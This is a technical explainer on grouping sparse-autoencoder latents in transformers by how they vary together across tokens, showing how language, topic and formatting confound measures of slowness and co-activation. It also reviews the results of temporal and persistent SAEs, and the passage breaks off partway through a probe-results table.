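# Confounds in grouping transformer features by how they vary together across tokens

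## What does it mean to group features by how they vary across tokens?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. One method tracks many of a language model's internal signals across a text and groups those that rise and fall together. Researchers hope that each group corresponds to one thing the model represents, with several parts that no single signal captures. Whether they are right depends on what else could make the signals move together.

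### Activations, features and latents

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a list of numbers for each token and passes this list through a stack of layers, each of which computes something and adds its result back in. The running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a vector called the *activation*. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) examines two models, Pythia-160m and Gemma2-2b, whose activations have 768 and 2,304 coordinates respectively.

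A *feature* is a property of the text that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the token naming a month. Many features seem to correspond to directions. When the property holds, the activation contains some multiple of a fixed vector, and one can read the feature by projecting the activation onto that vector. This view is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) separates two claims in the hypothesis, that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation is a sum of a few representations, and disputes only the first.

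A model probably represents many more features than its activations have coordinates, so the directions overlap slightly, and looking at the coordinates one by one reveals little. The common tool for this problem is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each activation x from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

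The function σ sets most entries of f(x) to zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ while limiting the number of nonzero entries with either a penalty or a fixed budget. Each entry of f(x) is a *latent*, and the matching column of W_dec is its decoder direction. A latent *fires* at a token when it is nonzero there. The temporal SAE experiments used dictionaries of about 16,000 latents with a budget of 20 nonzero latents per token.

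Some features need more than one direction. Weekdays form a cycle, in which Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, and no arrangement of seven points on a line has that property. A circle does, with weekday k at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). The circle needs two directions, and the set of all combinations of those directions is the *subspace* that the feature occupies. Engels and colleagues found such circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. Their interventions on the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use the circles for calendar arithmetic. They therefore define a feature as a function from a subset of inputs to a space of one or more dimensions, and they give a formal test for whether a multidimensional feature breaks down into simpler ones.

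### Why researchers have to search for the members of a subspace

An SAE has no unit for a circle. It could cover the weekday plane with two latents, but then both would often have to fire at once, and the training objective charges for that. Engels and colleagues argue that the SAE will instead learn many directions spread around the plane, each good for a small part of it. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a version of this claim. Suppose that a feature fills out d dimensions, that at most k latents may fire for it, with k smaller than d, and that the SAE must rebuild vectors of length t to within an error ε. The number of directions it needs then grows at least in proportion to

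(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

For a plane and one latent at a time, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. For a three-dimensional feature, it quadruples the bound. A larger budget does not always help. Dalili and Mahdavi show that under the common penalty on the summed size of the latents, an extra direction inside the subspace lowers the loss even when the dictionary already contains a full basis. They claim this only for that penalty, not for SAEs with a fixed budget. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they identified 77 latents that respond to names of months, and the 12 most important supplied only 28% of the set's total output on those names.

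One remedy is to change the training objective. Dalili and Mahdavi replace each decoder direction with a small subspace and apply the sparsity limit to whole subspaces. Two of the eight groups that respond to months carried 67% of the eight groups' combined output, and the averages for the twelve months formed a ring in calendar order inside the leading group. Reconstruction is somewhat worse with this method.

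The other remedy keeps the ordinary SAE and groups its latents afterwards. Engels and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above a threshold, and took each connected set as a group. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time to look at the shape. This procedure does not use information about when the latents fire. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, report that similarity of direction may not be enough to find curved, low-dimensional structures, so they look at firing patterns. If a few latents jointly span the subspace, they fire together. If many latents each cover a short stretch of the curve, as one would expect of a latent that responds to Monday and another that responds to Tuesday, the firing of one tends to exclude the others, and a method that looks only for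 positive association would miss the group.

### Three measures of varying together

Below, y(t) is the value of a signal at token t. The signal is either a latent or the projection of the activation onto some direction. E is the average over token positions.

*Slowness* measures how little a signal changes from one token to the next:

Δ(y) = E[(y(t+1) − y(t))²], with E[y] = 0 and E[y²] = 1

Without the two conditions, one could make any signal look slow by shrinking it, and a constant would be the slowest of all. Wiskott (2003), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, states the problem in continuous time, with a derivative in place of the difference, and requires each new signal to be uncorrelated with those already found, so that the second is not a copy of the first. Work on video, such as *Manifold Regularized Slow Feature Analysis for Dynamic Texture Recognition* (2017), uses the step-by-step form.

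Multiplying out the square gives Δ = 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the signal's values at neighbouring tokens. Noise that is independent from token to token therefore scores 2, and a signal that flips its sign at every token scores 4. A signal that spends equal time at +1 and −1 and switches once every 500 tokens scores 0.008. A latent that fires at rare, isolated tokens scores about 2, the same as noise. The name of a weekday takes up only one or two tokens, so slowness would pick up the weekday circle only if the model carried the day forward into the activations of later tokens.

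Slowness also scores one signal at a time, so it yields groups only indirectly. Wiskott proves that when several optimal signals have the same Δ, every rotation among them is an equally good solution, so the analysis determines their subspace but not the axes within it. For example, a sine and a cosine of the same frequency have the same Δ, and together they trace a circle. But two unrelated signals that happen to change at the same rate would also end up in the same group.

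*Windowed co-activation* compares how often two latents i and j fire near each other with how often they would do so if they were independent:

R(W) = P(i fires at t, and j fires within W tokens of t) / [P(i fires at t) × P(j fires within W tokens of t)]

A value of 1 means the two latents fire independently, and larger values mean they fire near each other more often than chance. With W = 0, the ratio counts only firings at the same token. The Monday and Tuesday latents would then score near zero, while a window of 20 tokens would include both in a timetable. With a very wide window, the ratio measures little more than whether both latents fire in the same documents.

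The denominator is the chance that j fires somewhere in the window, and it is safer to estimate this by counting windows directly. Calculating it from j's rate per token treats j's firings as independent, which can be badly wrong when they cluster. For example, consider a latent that fires at 0.1% of tokens, always in runs of ten. For a window of 20 tokens on either side, assuming independence gives about 4%, but the true figure is about 0.5%. The expected rate would be eight times too high, which could hide a real association.

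*Energy correlation* is the correlation of the squared signals:

corr(y_i², y_j²)

Squaring is useful because the two coordinates of a circle are uncorrelated in the ordinary sense. Let the weekday feature be on at a share p of tokens, with strength 1 and all seven days equally common, and let y_1 and y_2 be its cosine and sine coordinates. Their plain correlation is zero. The correlation of their squares is (1 − 2p)/(3 − 2p), which is about 0.33 if weekdays turn up at 1% of tokens. At p = 1/2 it is zero, and if the feature were on at every token it would be −1, since the two squares would then always add up to 1. So a positive score comes from the two coordinates switching on and off together, and the circle as such contributes nothing to it. Two directions with independent random signs and a shared on/off switch would score a full 1, three times as much as the real circle. (The measure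 suits signed projections. The latents of an ordinary SAE are never negative, so for them squaring mostly gives extra weight to strong firings.)

### Token order as time

These measures come from research on vision, much of it on moving images. Wiskott observes that the objects around us change over seconds, while the response of a single receptor in the retina can jump with every small movement of the eye. The parts of one object persist and move together, so a slowly changing signal is a good candidate for representing something in the world. Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, turned this idea into an algorithm that expands the input with nonlinear combinations, then applies principal component analysis to the expanded signal and its time derivative to find the outputs that change most slowly. Their simulated visual networks learned to recognise objects regardless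 of position, size or rotation, although performance fell when one network had to learn several of these invariances at once. Averaging over time would also produce slow signals, but the Bochum neuroinformatics institute's page *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)* describes this as "a cheap but useless way of achieving slowness". The method avoids it by computing each output from the input at a single moment.

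Energy correlation came out of work on still images. Hyvärinen and Hoyer's *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images* (2000) split image patches into subspaces and made the lengths of the projections onto these subspaces as independent as possible. The resulting units responded to a pattern regardless of its phase or small shifts, like the complex cells of the visual cortex. *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki, 2001) then proposed arranging supposedly independent components by using the dependence that remained between them as a distance, which is already grouping by co-variation. The closest precedent for the work on language models is Hurri and Hyvärinen's *Temporal Coherence, Natural Image Sequences, and the Visual Cortex*. They fitted a matrix that predicts the strength of every filter's response from the strengths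 of all filters' responses 40 milliseconds earlier, using 200,000 samples of natural video, and treated its entries as similarities between filters. Filters placed close together mostly had similar orientations and nearby positions.

Applying this to text means treating token order as time, on the grounds that meaning lasts longer than a single word. The temporal SAE work gives the example of a sentence about photosynthesis, where the subject of plant biology holds throughout but "plural noun" holds for only a token or two. The analogy with video is loose, because an object in one frame is nearly always still there in the next, whereas a weekday mentioned at one token is usually not mentioned at the next. Attention also moves information between tokens, so a transformer can mix earlier tokens into the current activation and do internally the averaging that slow feature analysis was designed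 to exclude.

### What counts as a confound

A *confound* here is any cause of co-variation other than the shared subspace that the grouping is meant to reveal. Suppose a tenth of a corpus is in French, and two latents fire only in French text. Within it, each fires on 2% of tokens, independently of the other. Over the whole corpus, each fires on 0.2% of tokens, so independence predicts a joint rate of 0.0004%, but the actual joint rate is 0.004%. The ratio of actual to predicted, R(0), is therefore 10, regardless of the latents' decoder directions.

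Language is only one of the causes that can do this:

- Document-level signals, such as topic, language and formatting, stay nearly constant through a text and move everything that depends on them.
- Two unrelated signals that both change slowly can agree over a long stretch by chance.
- Models represent a token's position, and other signals may drift with it.
- Under the causal mask a token may attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so neighbouring activations draw on nearly the same input.
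- Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first, that receive much attention whatever their content. Massive activations are extremely large, nearly constant values in a few fixed coordinates at a few tokens.

Features can also occur together because the things they represent do, as with hospitals and doctors, but this is no obvious reason for a model to place them in the same subspace.

Which of these causes to remove depends on the goal of the search. Bhalla and Oesterling's group built their temporal SAEs to recover the subject and context of a passage, so for them a signal that stays on through a whole document is a success. But in a search for the weekday circle, the same signal groups latents that share only the documents they fire in.

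## Why do topic, language and formatting win any test of slowness?

Signals for topic, language and formatting change mostly at document boundaries, which are far rarer than tokens, so these signals score extremely well on slowness. They also make unrelated latents fire together.

### The score of a signal that changes only between documents

Suppose a researcher packs documents of L tokens end to end and measures a signal with mean 0 and variance 1. The signal keeps one value throughout a document and takes a new, independent value in the next. Inside a document, the difference y(t+1) − y(t) is zero. At a boundary, the difference between two independent values of variance 1 has an expected square of 1 + 1 = 2. One step in L crosses a boundary, so

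Δ = 2/L

With L = 1,000, the document-level signal scores 0.002. A fairly persistent concept that comes and goes within a text, with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring tokens, scores 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1. That is far better than the 2 of independent noise, but fifty times worse than the document-level signal. To match that signal, the concept would need a correlation of 0.999.

If a share q of documents are in French, a signal that is 1 in French and 0 elsewhere has variance q(1 − q), and its expected squared change at a document boundary is 2q(1 − q). The ratio of expected squared change to variance is therefore 2, regardless of how common the property is.

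But noise raises the score a lot. Suppose that a share s of the signal's variance is constant within documents and the rest is independent noise at each token. The score becomes 2s/L + 2(1 − s). With 5% noise this is 0.102, slightly worse than the concept's score, so a single latent that tracks French may not look slow. Slow feature analysis, however, searches for the slowest combination of coordinates, and a combination can average the noise away.

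### Why these signals fill the first components

Each output of slow feature analysis must be uncorrelated with the slower outputs before it. If there were only one document-level signal, it would be the first output and the concept could be the second.

In practice, many signals are constant within documents. Any weighted sum of them is too, so it also scores 2/L. If the activations contain K such signals, none a weighted sum of the others, the analysis can find K uncorrelated outputs that all score 0.002. The concept that scores 0.1 then ranks K + 1 at best. Because the K signals tie, only their subspace is determined, so the early components need not match any single language or topic.

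K can easily be large. A property with n categories gives up to n − 1 uncorrelated signals, so 15 languages and 20 topics give up to 33. If the model also has separate directions for combinations, such as sport in French, the limit rises to 15 × 20 − 1 = 299.

Indirect evidence suggests that models represent combinations like these. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) studied words with both a slang and a literal sense, such as "fire" and "sick", in English, Hebrew and Russian. They listed the 100 SAE latents in Gemma 2 9B that most favoured the slang sense in each language. At layer 20, 210 latents appeared on only one language's list, 30 on two and 10 on all three, so most of the signal for informality was specific to one language. They looked only at the slang words, so the result does not show that these latents stay on throughout an informal document.

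### How documents create co-activation

The law of total covariance separates what happens inside documents from what differs between them. For two signals X and Y, and with D standing for the document a token comes from,

Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | D)] + Cov(E[X | D], E[Y | D])

The first term is the covariance within documents, averaged over documents. The second is the covariance of the document means. Both weight each document by its number of tokens.

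The two French latents from the earlier example would still co-activate at 10 times the chance rate if each fired on half the tokens of French documents. As before, 10% of the text is in French, documents are of equal length, and the latents fire independently of each other within French documents and never elsewhere. Each latent then fires on 5% of all tokens, and they co-activate on 2.5%, compared with 0.25% by chance.

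To get the correlation, count each latent as 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise:

- Inside French documents the covariance is zero, because the latents are independent. Elsewhere both are always 0, so the covariance is zero there too, and the first term vanishes.
- The document means are 0.5 in French documents and 0 in the others. Their covariance is 0.5² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0225.
- Each latent has variance 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

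The correlation is 0.0225 / 0.0475 = 0.47, and all of it comes from differences between documents. Within French text, whether one latent fires doesn't help predict whether the other does.

For documents of a type that makes up a share q of the corpus, and latents that fire on a share r of the tokens in them, the general results are

co-activation ratio = 1/q

correlation = r(1 − q) / (1 − qr)

The ratio depends only on how rare the document type is, while the correlation depends mostly on how densely the latents fire. At the 2% firing rate of the earlier example, the ratio is the same but the correlation is only 0.018. A method that groups by ratio would put these latents together, but a method with a correlation threshold would probably miss them.

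The split also applies to squared signals. If two directions both have large projections in the same documents, their squared projections correlate even if the sizes of the projections are unrelated from token to token within each document.

The French latents also show how averaging produces slowness. A single latent scores about 1.05, because it switches on and off at random within French text. The sum of 22 latents scores just under 0.1, which makes it slower than the concept, and sums of more latents approach 2/L.

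### Language

Language is the clearest document-level signal, since most documents use only one. The exceptions are quotations, borrowed phrases and texts that switch between languages.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched Llama 3.2 1B for latents tied to one of 15 languages. Their SAEs reconstruct the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, which add to the residual stream. A latent had to fire on more than 10% of a language's tokens and in at least 98% of its example texts, and less than half as often in every other language. Of about two million latents, 540 qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers. Latents for the same language often fired on the same tokens, and the strengths of some were moderately to highly correlated. With firing rates this high, a shared language is enough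 to produce much of that overlap.

Language-specific latents respond to the surrounding text as well as to individual words. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a French or Korean noun activated Gemma 2 2B's Spanish latents more strongly when it followed Spanish text than when it stood alone. The Spanish text also weakened the latent for the noun's own language, and both effects were larger in deeper layers. This is what one would expect if these latents carry the language of the surrounding text forward onto each token.

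The model also uses these signals. When Deng and colleagues removed the directions of the top two latents for a language from the residual stream, the model's prediction loss rose much more in that language than in others. *LangFIR* (2026) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, with generally larger effects in later layers. For French in Gemma 2 2B, removing both latents at some layers did more damage than the two separate removals added together. So two latents that share a document-level signal may also have a joint function, and grouping them is not necessarily a mistake. The covariance split shows only that co-activation alone is not enough to tell whether they belong together.

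These latents track written form more closely than language itself. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compared Hindi in its native script with the same sentences in Latin letters, and found that the two versions activated almost entirely different language-associated latents in Llama 3.2 1B. Across languages with non-Latin scripts, the sets for native and romanised text typically shared less than 30% of their combined members, and the romanised sets had almost nothing in common with the English ones. Shuffling the words inside each sentence changed the sets much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai, the overlap between the original and shuffled versions was often above 70%. A corpus with Hindi in both scripts therefore probably contains two document-level signals, though a researcher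 labelling by language would expect one.

### Topic

Topic is less constant, since a long article moves through several topics, though a short news story may have only one. Still, Bhalla and colleagues designed their temporal SAEs assuming that high-level properties, including meaning and intent, stay nearly the same throughout a sequence. A property that stays exactly the same throughout each sequence is the signal that scores 2/L.

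Experiments with frequency filters support the link between topic and slowness. These filters treat the values of one activation coordinate across a text as a wave and keep only its slow or fast part. *Language Through a Prism* (2020) found that the slowest part was best for classifying the topic of newsgroup posts and the fastest part was best for identifying parts of speech. *Spectral Probing* (2022) repeated the topic test. A classifier reached 41.3% accuracy on the unfiltered representations and 71.2% on the lowest-frequency band alone, so the faster variation was mostly interfering with topic classification.

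Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of this persistence depends on the document. Using ordinary SAEs for Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B, they measured how long the activation stayed aligned with a latent's decoder direction after the latent fired. The alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences that joined sentences from different documents. Both kinds of text had intact sentences, so the difference came from what the sentences of one document have in common. That includes topic, language, style and formatting, which the experiment did not separate.

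Other signals last for part of a document. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) describes latents in Gemma 2 2B that fire over long stretches of text. They often come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, and the active member often switches when the topic changes. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

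Sun and colleagues then steered the model along such directions and asked a language model to judge which pair member's examples the output matched. For the pairs that steered most reliably, the judge found the match unclear in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The directions may therefore mark whichever topic is currently active rather than a fixed topic. A slowness test would rate such a direction highly, although it has no consistent meaning across the corpus.

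### Why topical words cluster

Topic also affects latents that fire on single words, because authors repeat the words their subject requires. Linguists call this clustering *burstiness*.

Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond word frequency*, measured the gaps between uses of the same word in a discussion group about evolution and creationism with about 200 million words. They found that the chance of a gap longer than τ words is close to

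exp(−aτ^β)

When β = 1, a word is scattered at random, and smaller values mean more clustering. "Theory" and "also" each appeared about once every 820 words on average, but β was 0.46 for "theory" and 0.85 for "also". Under these fitted curves, "theory" has about a 43% chance of returning within 100 words of its last use, and "also" about 16%, compared with about 11% for a word of the same frequency scattered at random. The most clustered words of moderate frequency included "design", "selection" and "intelligent", which are part of the vocabulary of that debate, while "once" and "certainly" were close to random.

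Topical words also cluster by document. *Know thy corpus!* (2020) gives Kenneth Church's rule that if a topical word appears in a text with probability p, the chance of seeing it twice is about p/2, whereas independence would give p². For p = 1%, that is 0.5% instead of 0.01%.

This is enough to make two word-specific latents look related. Suppose one latent fires on "selection" and another on "design". Each fires on 1% of tokens in the same 5% of documents and on 0.01% of tokens in the rest, and within any document they fire independently. They never fire on the same token, so their same-token ratio is zero. But with a window of 10 tokens on either side, the co-activation ratio is about 14, even though nothing in the example puts the two words in a shared subspace.

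The clustering exists in the text before a transformer processes it. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (Degli Esposti and Montemurro, 2026) replaced each word in 28 literary and scientific texts with a fixed vector that ignores context. For each text, it took the 20 directions of greatest variation and marked the 5% of words with the highest values on each. It measured burstiness as the standard deviation of the gaps between marked words, divided by the mean gap. If the marked words occurred independently, this ratio would be about 0.975.

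For every text and every direction, the values were burstier in the original word order than in either control. One control shuffled the words at random, which leaves the directions and the distribution of values unchanged, so the difference comes from word order. The directions are uncorrelated with one another by construction, so signals with no overall correlation can each arrive in bursts. A windowed measure could still link them if their bursts fall in the same places.

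### Formatting

Formatting can last for a whole document or only part of one. A source code file is code from beginning to end, and a transcript may keep its layout throughout. But a tutorial switches between prose and code blocks, and lists, tables and quoted passages start and stop within a document.

For a property that is on for a share p of tokens, in spans of average length ℓ, the slowness score is

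Δ = 2 / (ℓ(1 − p))

Code blocks that average 100 tokens and cover 5% of the corpus score 0.021, which is ten times worse than a document-level signal but five times better than the concept's score of 0.1. Sentence-long spans of about 20 tokens score roughly the same as the concept.

Span-level signals can still cause co-variation after a researcher subtracts each document's mean, because they change within the document. When a code block begins, vocabulary, punctuation and indentation change at once, so latents for semicolons and leading spaces will tend to fire in the same stretches. A quoted passage can change the language, topic and formality at the same point.

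Models have latents for formatting and style. *SteerRM* (2026) examined reward models, which score a language model's answers. It used pairs of texts with the same content, one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullets and one without. It averaged each latent's activation over the tokens of each text and kept the latents that were most active in the formatted versions. Because of this averaging, the method finds both latents that stay on throughout a text and latents that fire only at the markup. Andrylie and colleagues found two English latents in layer 15 of Llama 3.2 1B that seem to separate styles of writing. One fires on conversational and narrative fragments, the other on the dates, references and lists of formal prose.

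### How packing, truncation and corpus mix change the result

L in 2/L depends partly on how the researcher prepares the data. If the researcher keeps the first 256 tokens of each document and packs these pieces together, a constant signal scores 0.0078. With 1,024 tokens it scores 0.002. If documents vary in length, L is their average length, provided the signal is unrelated to length.

The result changes more when the researcher leaves out steps that cross from one text to the next. A signal that is constant within each text then scores exactly 0, as long as the mean and variance are still calculated over the whole corpus, and no concept that changes within a text can beat it. Bhalla and colleagues train on pairs of adjacent tokens, shuffled into batches. Their loss rewards high-level latents for being similar within a pair and different between pairs, and a signal that identifies the document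 meets both conditions.

Truncation can also turn a span-level signal into a document-level one. A subtopic that lasts 1,000 tokens in a long article can fill several 256-token pieces. If the analysis treats each piece as a separate document, the covariance caused by that subtopic moves from the within-document term to the between-document term.

The mix of documents affects each measure differently. For the two French latents, the formulas give:

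| French share of corpus | Co-activation ratio | Correlation if they fire on 50% of French tokens | Correlation if they fire on 2% of French tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.47 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.33 | 0.010 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Deng and colleagues note that multilingual text made up only about 3% of Llama 3's training data, so any single language in that text has a smaller share. In a corpus with this mix, one should by default expect ratios of 100 or more between latents for the same minor language, so the first row is not an extreme case.

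Rarity has the opposite effect on slowness when there is noise. Suppose the activation moves by a fixed amount in French text, and independent noise has a variance of 0.1% of that amount squared. If 10% of the text is French, the signal scores about 0.024 and beats the concept. If 1% is French, it scores about 0.19 and loses, because the French signal contributes much less variance while the noise stays the same.

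The SAE's own training data also affects which latents exist. Andrylie and colleagues used SAEs trained on multilingual text for Llama 3.2 1B and on mostly English text for Gemma 2. They suggest that because English dominates the training data, English latents are more finely divided and less likely to fire on a large share of tokens.

Using a corpus in one language removes the French effect completely, as the last row of the table shows. But the documents still differ in topic, style and formatting, and the signals for those properties then rank first.

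## What do slowness-based methods pick out in real language models?

The calculations so far used invented signals, but three methods for interpreting real models also use persistence along a text. Temporal SAEs train some latents to agree at neighbouring tokens, Persistent SAEs give every latent a memory, and Temporal Feature Analysis predicts each activation from earlier ones. All three mainly recover subject, topic and context, as intended. Someone looking for shared subspaces needs to know how much else they recover.

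### How temporal SAEs learn to agree with their neighbours

Before training a temporal SAE, Bhalla and colleagues divide its dictionary into a high-level group with 20% of the latents, about 3,200, and a low-level group with the other 80%. Training optimizes the high-level latents to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and all the latents to reconstruct it together, so the low-level ones fill in what the high-level ones miss. Matryoshka SAEs, one of the baselines, already have this nested structure.

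The new part is a contrastive loss on the high-level latents. A training batch holds N pairs of adjacent tokens. Let z_i be the high-level latents at the later token of pair i, z'_i those at the earlier token, and s the cosine similarity. The loss for pair i is

−ln [ exp(s(z_i, z'_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(z_i, z'_j)) ]

with the sum running over all N pairs. This is the loss of a classifier that has to pick a token's true predecessor out of N candidates. A matching term works in the other direction, from the earlier token to the later one. The wrong candidates matter because without them the latents could reach a perfect score by taking the same values everywhere.

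### Which codes the loss favours

SAE latents are never negative, so s lies between 0 and 1. If N = 1,024 and the other pairs in the batch come from unrelated documents, latents that are the same everywhere make all candidates score equally, and the loss in each direction is ln 1,024 = 6.93.

Now suppose that the high-level latents identify the document and do nothing else. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs, so the loss is

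ln(1 + 1,023/e) = 5.93

No code can score lower than this, since 1 and 0 are the best possible similarities, so document identity alone is enough to reach the minimum.

Other codes can get close too. A code that changed completely at every token would score 6.93, no better than a constant. A code that lasted for a sentence of 20 tokens and then changed would fail at one step in 20 and score 5.98. So the loss penalises codes that last only a token or two, but it hardly distinguishes codes that last a sentence from codes that last a document. Slowness distinguishes them much more sharply, scoring 0.1 for the sentence code and 0.002 for a signal that lasts 1,000 tokens.

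The small preference for documents also depends on how many documents are in a batch. A code that only identifies documents gives the same values to two pairs from the same document, so those values cannot distinguish a token's true predecessor from the one in the other pair. With documents of 1,000 tokens and sentences of 20, the document code and the sentence code score the same when the 1,024 pairs come from about 32 documents. If the pairs come from 8 documents, the document code scores 6.13 and the sentence code 5.99.

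Bhalla and colleagues shuffle their pairs but report neither the batch size nor the number of documents each batch draws on. Luo and colleagues retrained temporal SAEs as a baseline and processed about 2,048 activations per step, which would be about 1,024 pairs. After thorough shuffling, such a batch would probably draw on far more than 32 documents, in which case a document code is close to optimal.

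The high-level latents also have to reconstruct the activation, which a document identifier alone could not do well. The encoder is only a linear map followed by a threshold, so it can use only distinctions that are easy to read from the activation. I therefore expect the latents to encode the kind of document, such as its subject, genre or language, rather than a unique label for each text.

An ablation on Pythia-160m suggests that much of the method's performance comes from the comparison with other pairs. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on the squared difference between neighbours, accuracy fell by 0.10 at identifying the source text and by 0.07 at identifying its subject. The two losses also differ in form, so the ablation doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the comparison.

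### What the probes could and could not detect

These accuracies come from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the latents. Most of the probing used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. For each token, the probe had to predict one of three labels:

- The subject category of the question, which Bhalla and colleagues call semantics.
- The particular question the token came from, which they call context.
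- The token's part of speech, which they call syntax.

Temporal SAEs clearly beat ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on semantics and context, with little or no loss on syntax. The same trends appeared on Wikipedia and another web dataset, in both Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B.

The first two labels never change within a question, but part of speech changes at almost every token. The context label is a document identifier, and a code that only identified documents would be ideal for predicting it, so the success on context is what we would expect from the loss analysis. None of the labels lasts for a few sentences and then changes, so the probes cannot show whether the high-level latents also follow properties at that scale.

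Another ablation supports the same conclusion. Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so, instead of its immediate neighbour. The latents became better at telling texts apart, with accuracy on context rising by 0.11, but no better at recognising their subject, with accuracy on semantics falling by 0.02. Accuracy on syntax fell by 0.10.

Bhalla and colleagues also joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The most active latents changed at the joins, but some kept firing in later, unrelated passages. The researchers suggest that the model may retain the earlier context. If so, a latent's persistence reflects retained context as well as the current text. Within the biology question, some activity also rose and fell with the answer options, which shows that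 the latents can follow structure inside a document.

It is less certain that the high-level latents are reliably slow. To measure smoothness, Bhalla and colleagues took each active latent's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation at that step, and averaged over latents and texts. Lower scores are smoother. On Pythia-160m, the high-level latents scored 0.09 and the low-level ones 0.17. Luo and colleagues' retrained version reversed the order, with 0.18 for the high-level latents and 0.11 for the low-level ones. On Gemma 2 2B, both groups found 0.10 for the high-level latents and 0.15 for the low-level ones.

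This measure does not control for a latent's variance, so a latent that fires weakly can look smooth. In Gemma, the high-level latents were also smoother on a scale-free measure, the ratio of fast to slow variation, which was 3.85 for them and 13.96 for the low-level latents. The split between high-level and low-level latents therefore seems real in Gemma but doubtful in Pythia.

### Giving each latent its own memory

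Luo and colleagues wanted to avoid deciding in advance which latents should be slow. Their Persistent SAE computes sparse values a_j(t) at each token, like an ordinary SAE, but the decoder reads a running state:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

Each latent j has its own learned coefficient λ_j, between 0 and 0.999. At λ_j = 0 the latent has no memory, and as λ_j approaches 1 its state averages over more past tokens. Training raises λ_j only if carrying the value forward helps reconstruct later activations.

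Most latents have short memories. A latent's state halves in ln 2 / (−ln λ) tokens. In Pythia-160m the median λ is about 0.13, and even at the 95th percentile, 0.445, the state halves in less than one token. The slow latents that Luo and colleagues list as examples for Gemma have λ between 0.77 and 0.92, so their states halve in about 3 to 8 tokens. Training on sequences of 512 tokens instead of 32 raised the median in Pythia only from 0.122 to 0.151. The recurrence therefore carries information across phrases and sentences rather than documents, and a latent that stays active for hundreds of tokens must be firing repeatedly.

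The model's activations persist for much longer. Let p_j(t) be the projection of the activation onto the decoder direction of latent j. Luo and colleagues define persistence after τ tokens as

R_j(τ) = (E[p_j(t+τ) | j fires at t] − E[p_j]) / (E[p_j(t) | j fires at t] − E[p_j])

A value of 1 means that the full rise from when the latent fired remains, and 0 means that the projection has returned to its corpus average. They measured this on ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs at distances τ of up to 512 tokens. Persistence fell roughly as τ^(−0.32) in natural documents, and as τ^(−0.87) to τ^(−0.92) in control sequences that joined sentences from different documents. On these fits, about 26% of the value at one token remains after 64 tokens in natural text, but only 2–3% in the control.

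The long tail arises partly because the baseline E[p_j] is an average over the whole corpus. If a direction has a high projection throughout medical documents, its projection is already above the baseline when a latent fires in one, and R_j(τ) stays above zero until the document ends. This happens even if the model carries nothing forward from the firing itself. The control sequences remove this effect, but they also remove any running argument or recurring character.

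Luo and colleagues also found that a latent's past firing helps only slightly in reconstructing the current activation. Using the previous token's latents removed at most 0.89% of the error that an SAE had left, and using those from 32 tokens earlier removed at most 0.22% on Pythia. Latents from unrelated text gave no improvement.

### The subject probe and what averaging can do alone

The main evidence that slow latents carry high-level content is another probe on MMLU. Luo and colleagues joined segments from different subjects and trained a linear probe to name the subject at every token. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a token of the right subject above a token of another one, for which guessing gives 0.5. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

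| Latents available to the probe | 0.5% of latents | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random order | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary SAE averaged with λ = 0.9, random order | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary SAE with λ learned afterwards, slowest first | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE, random order | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

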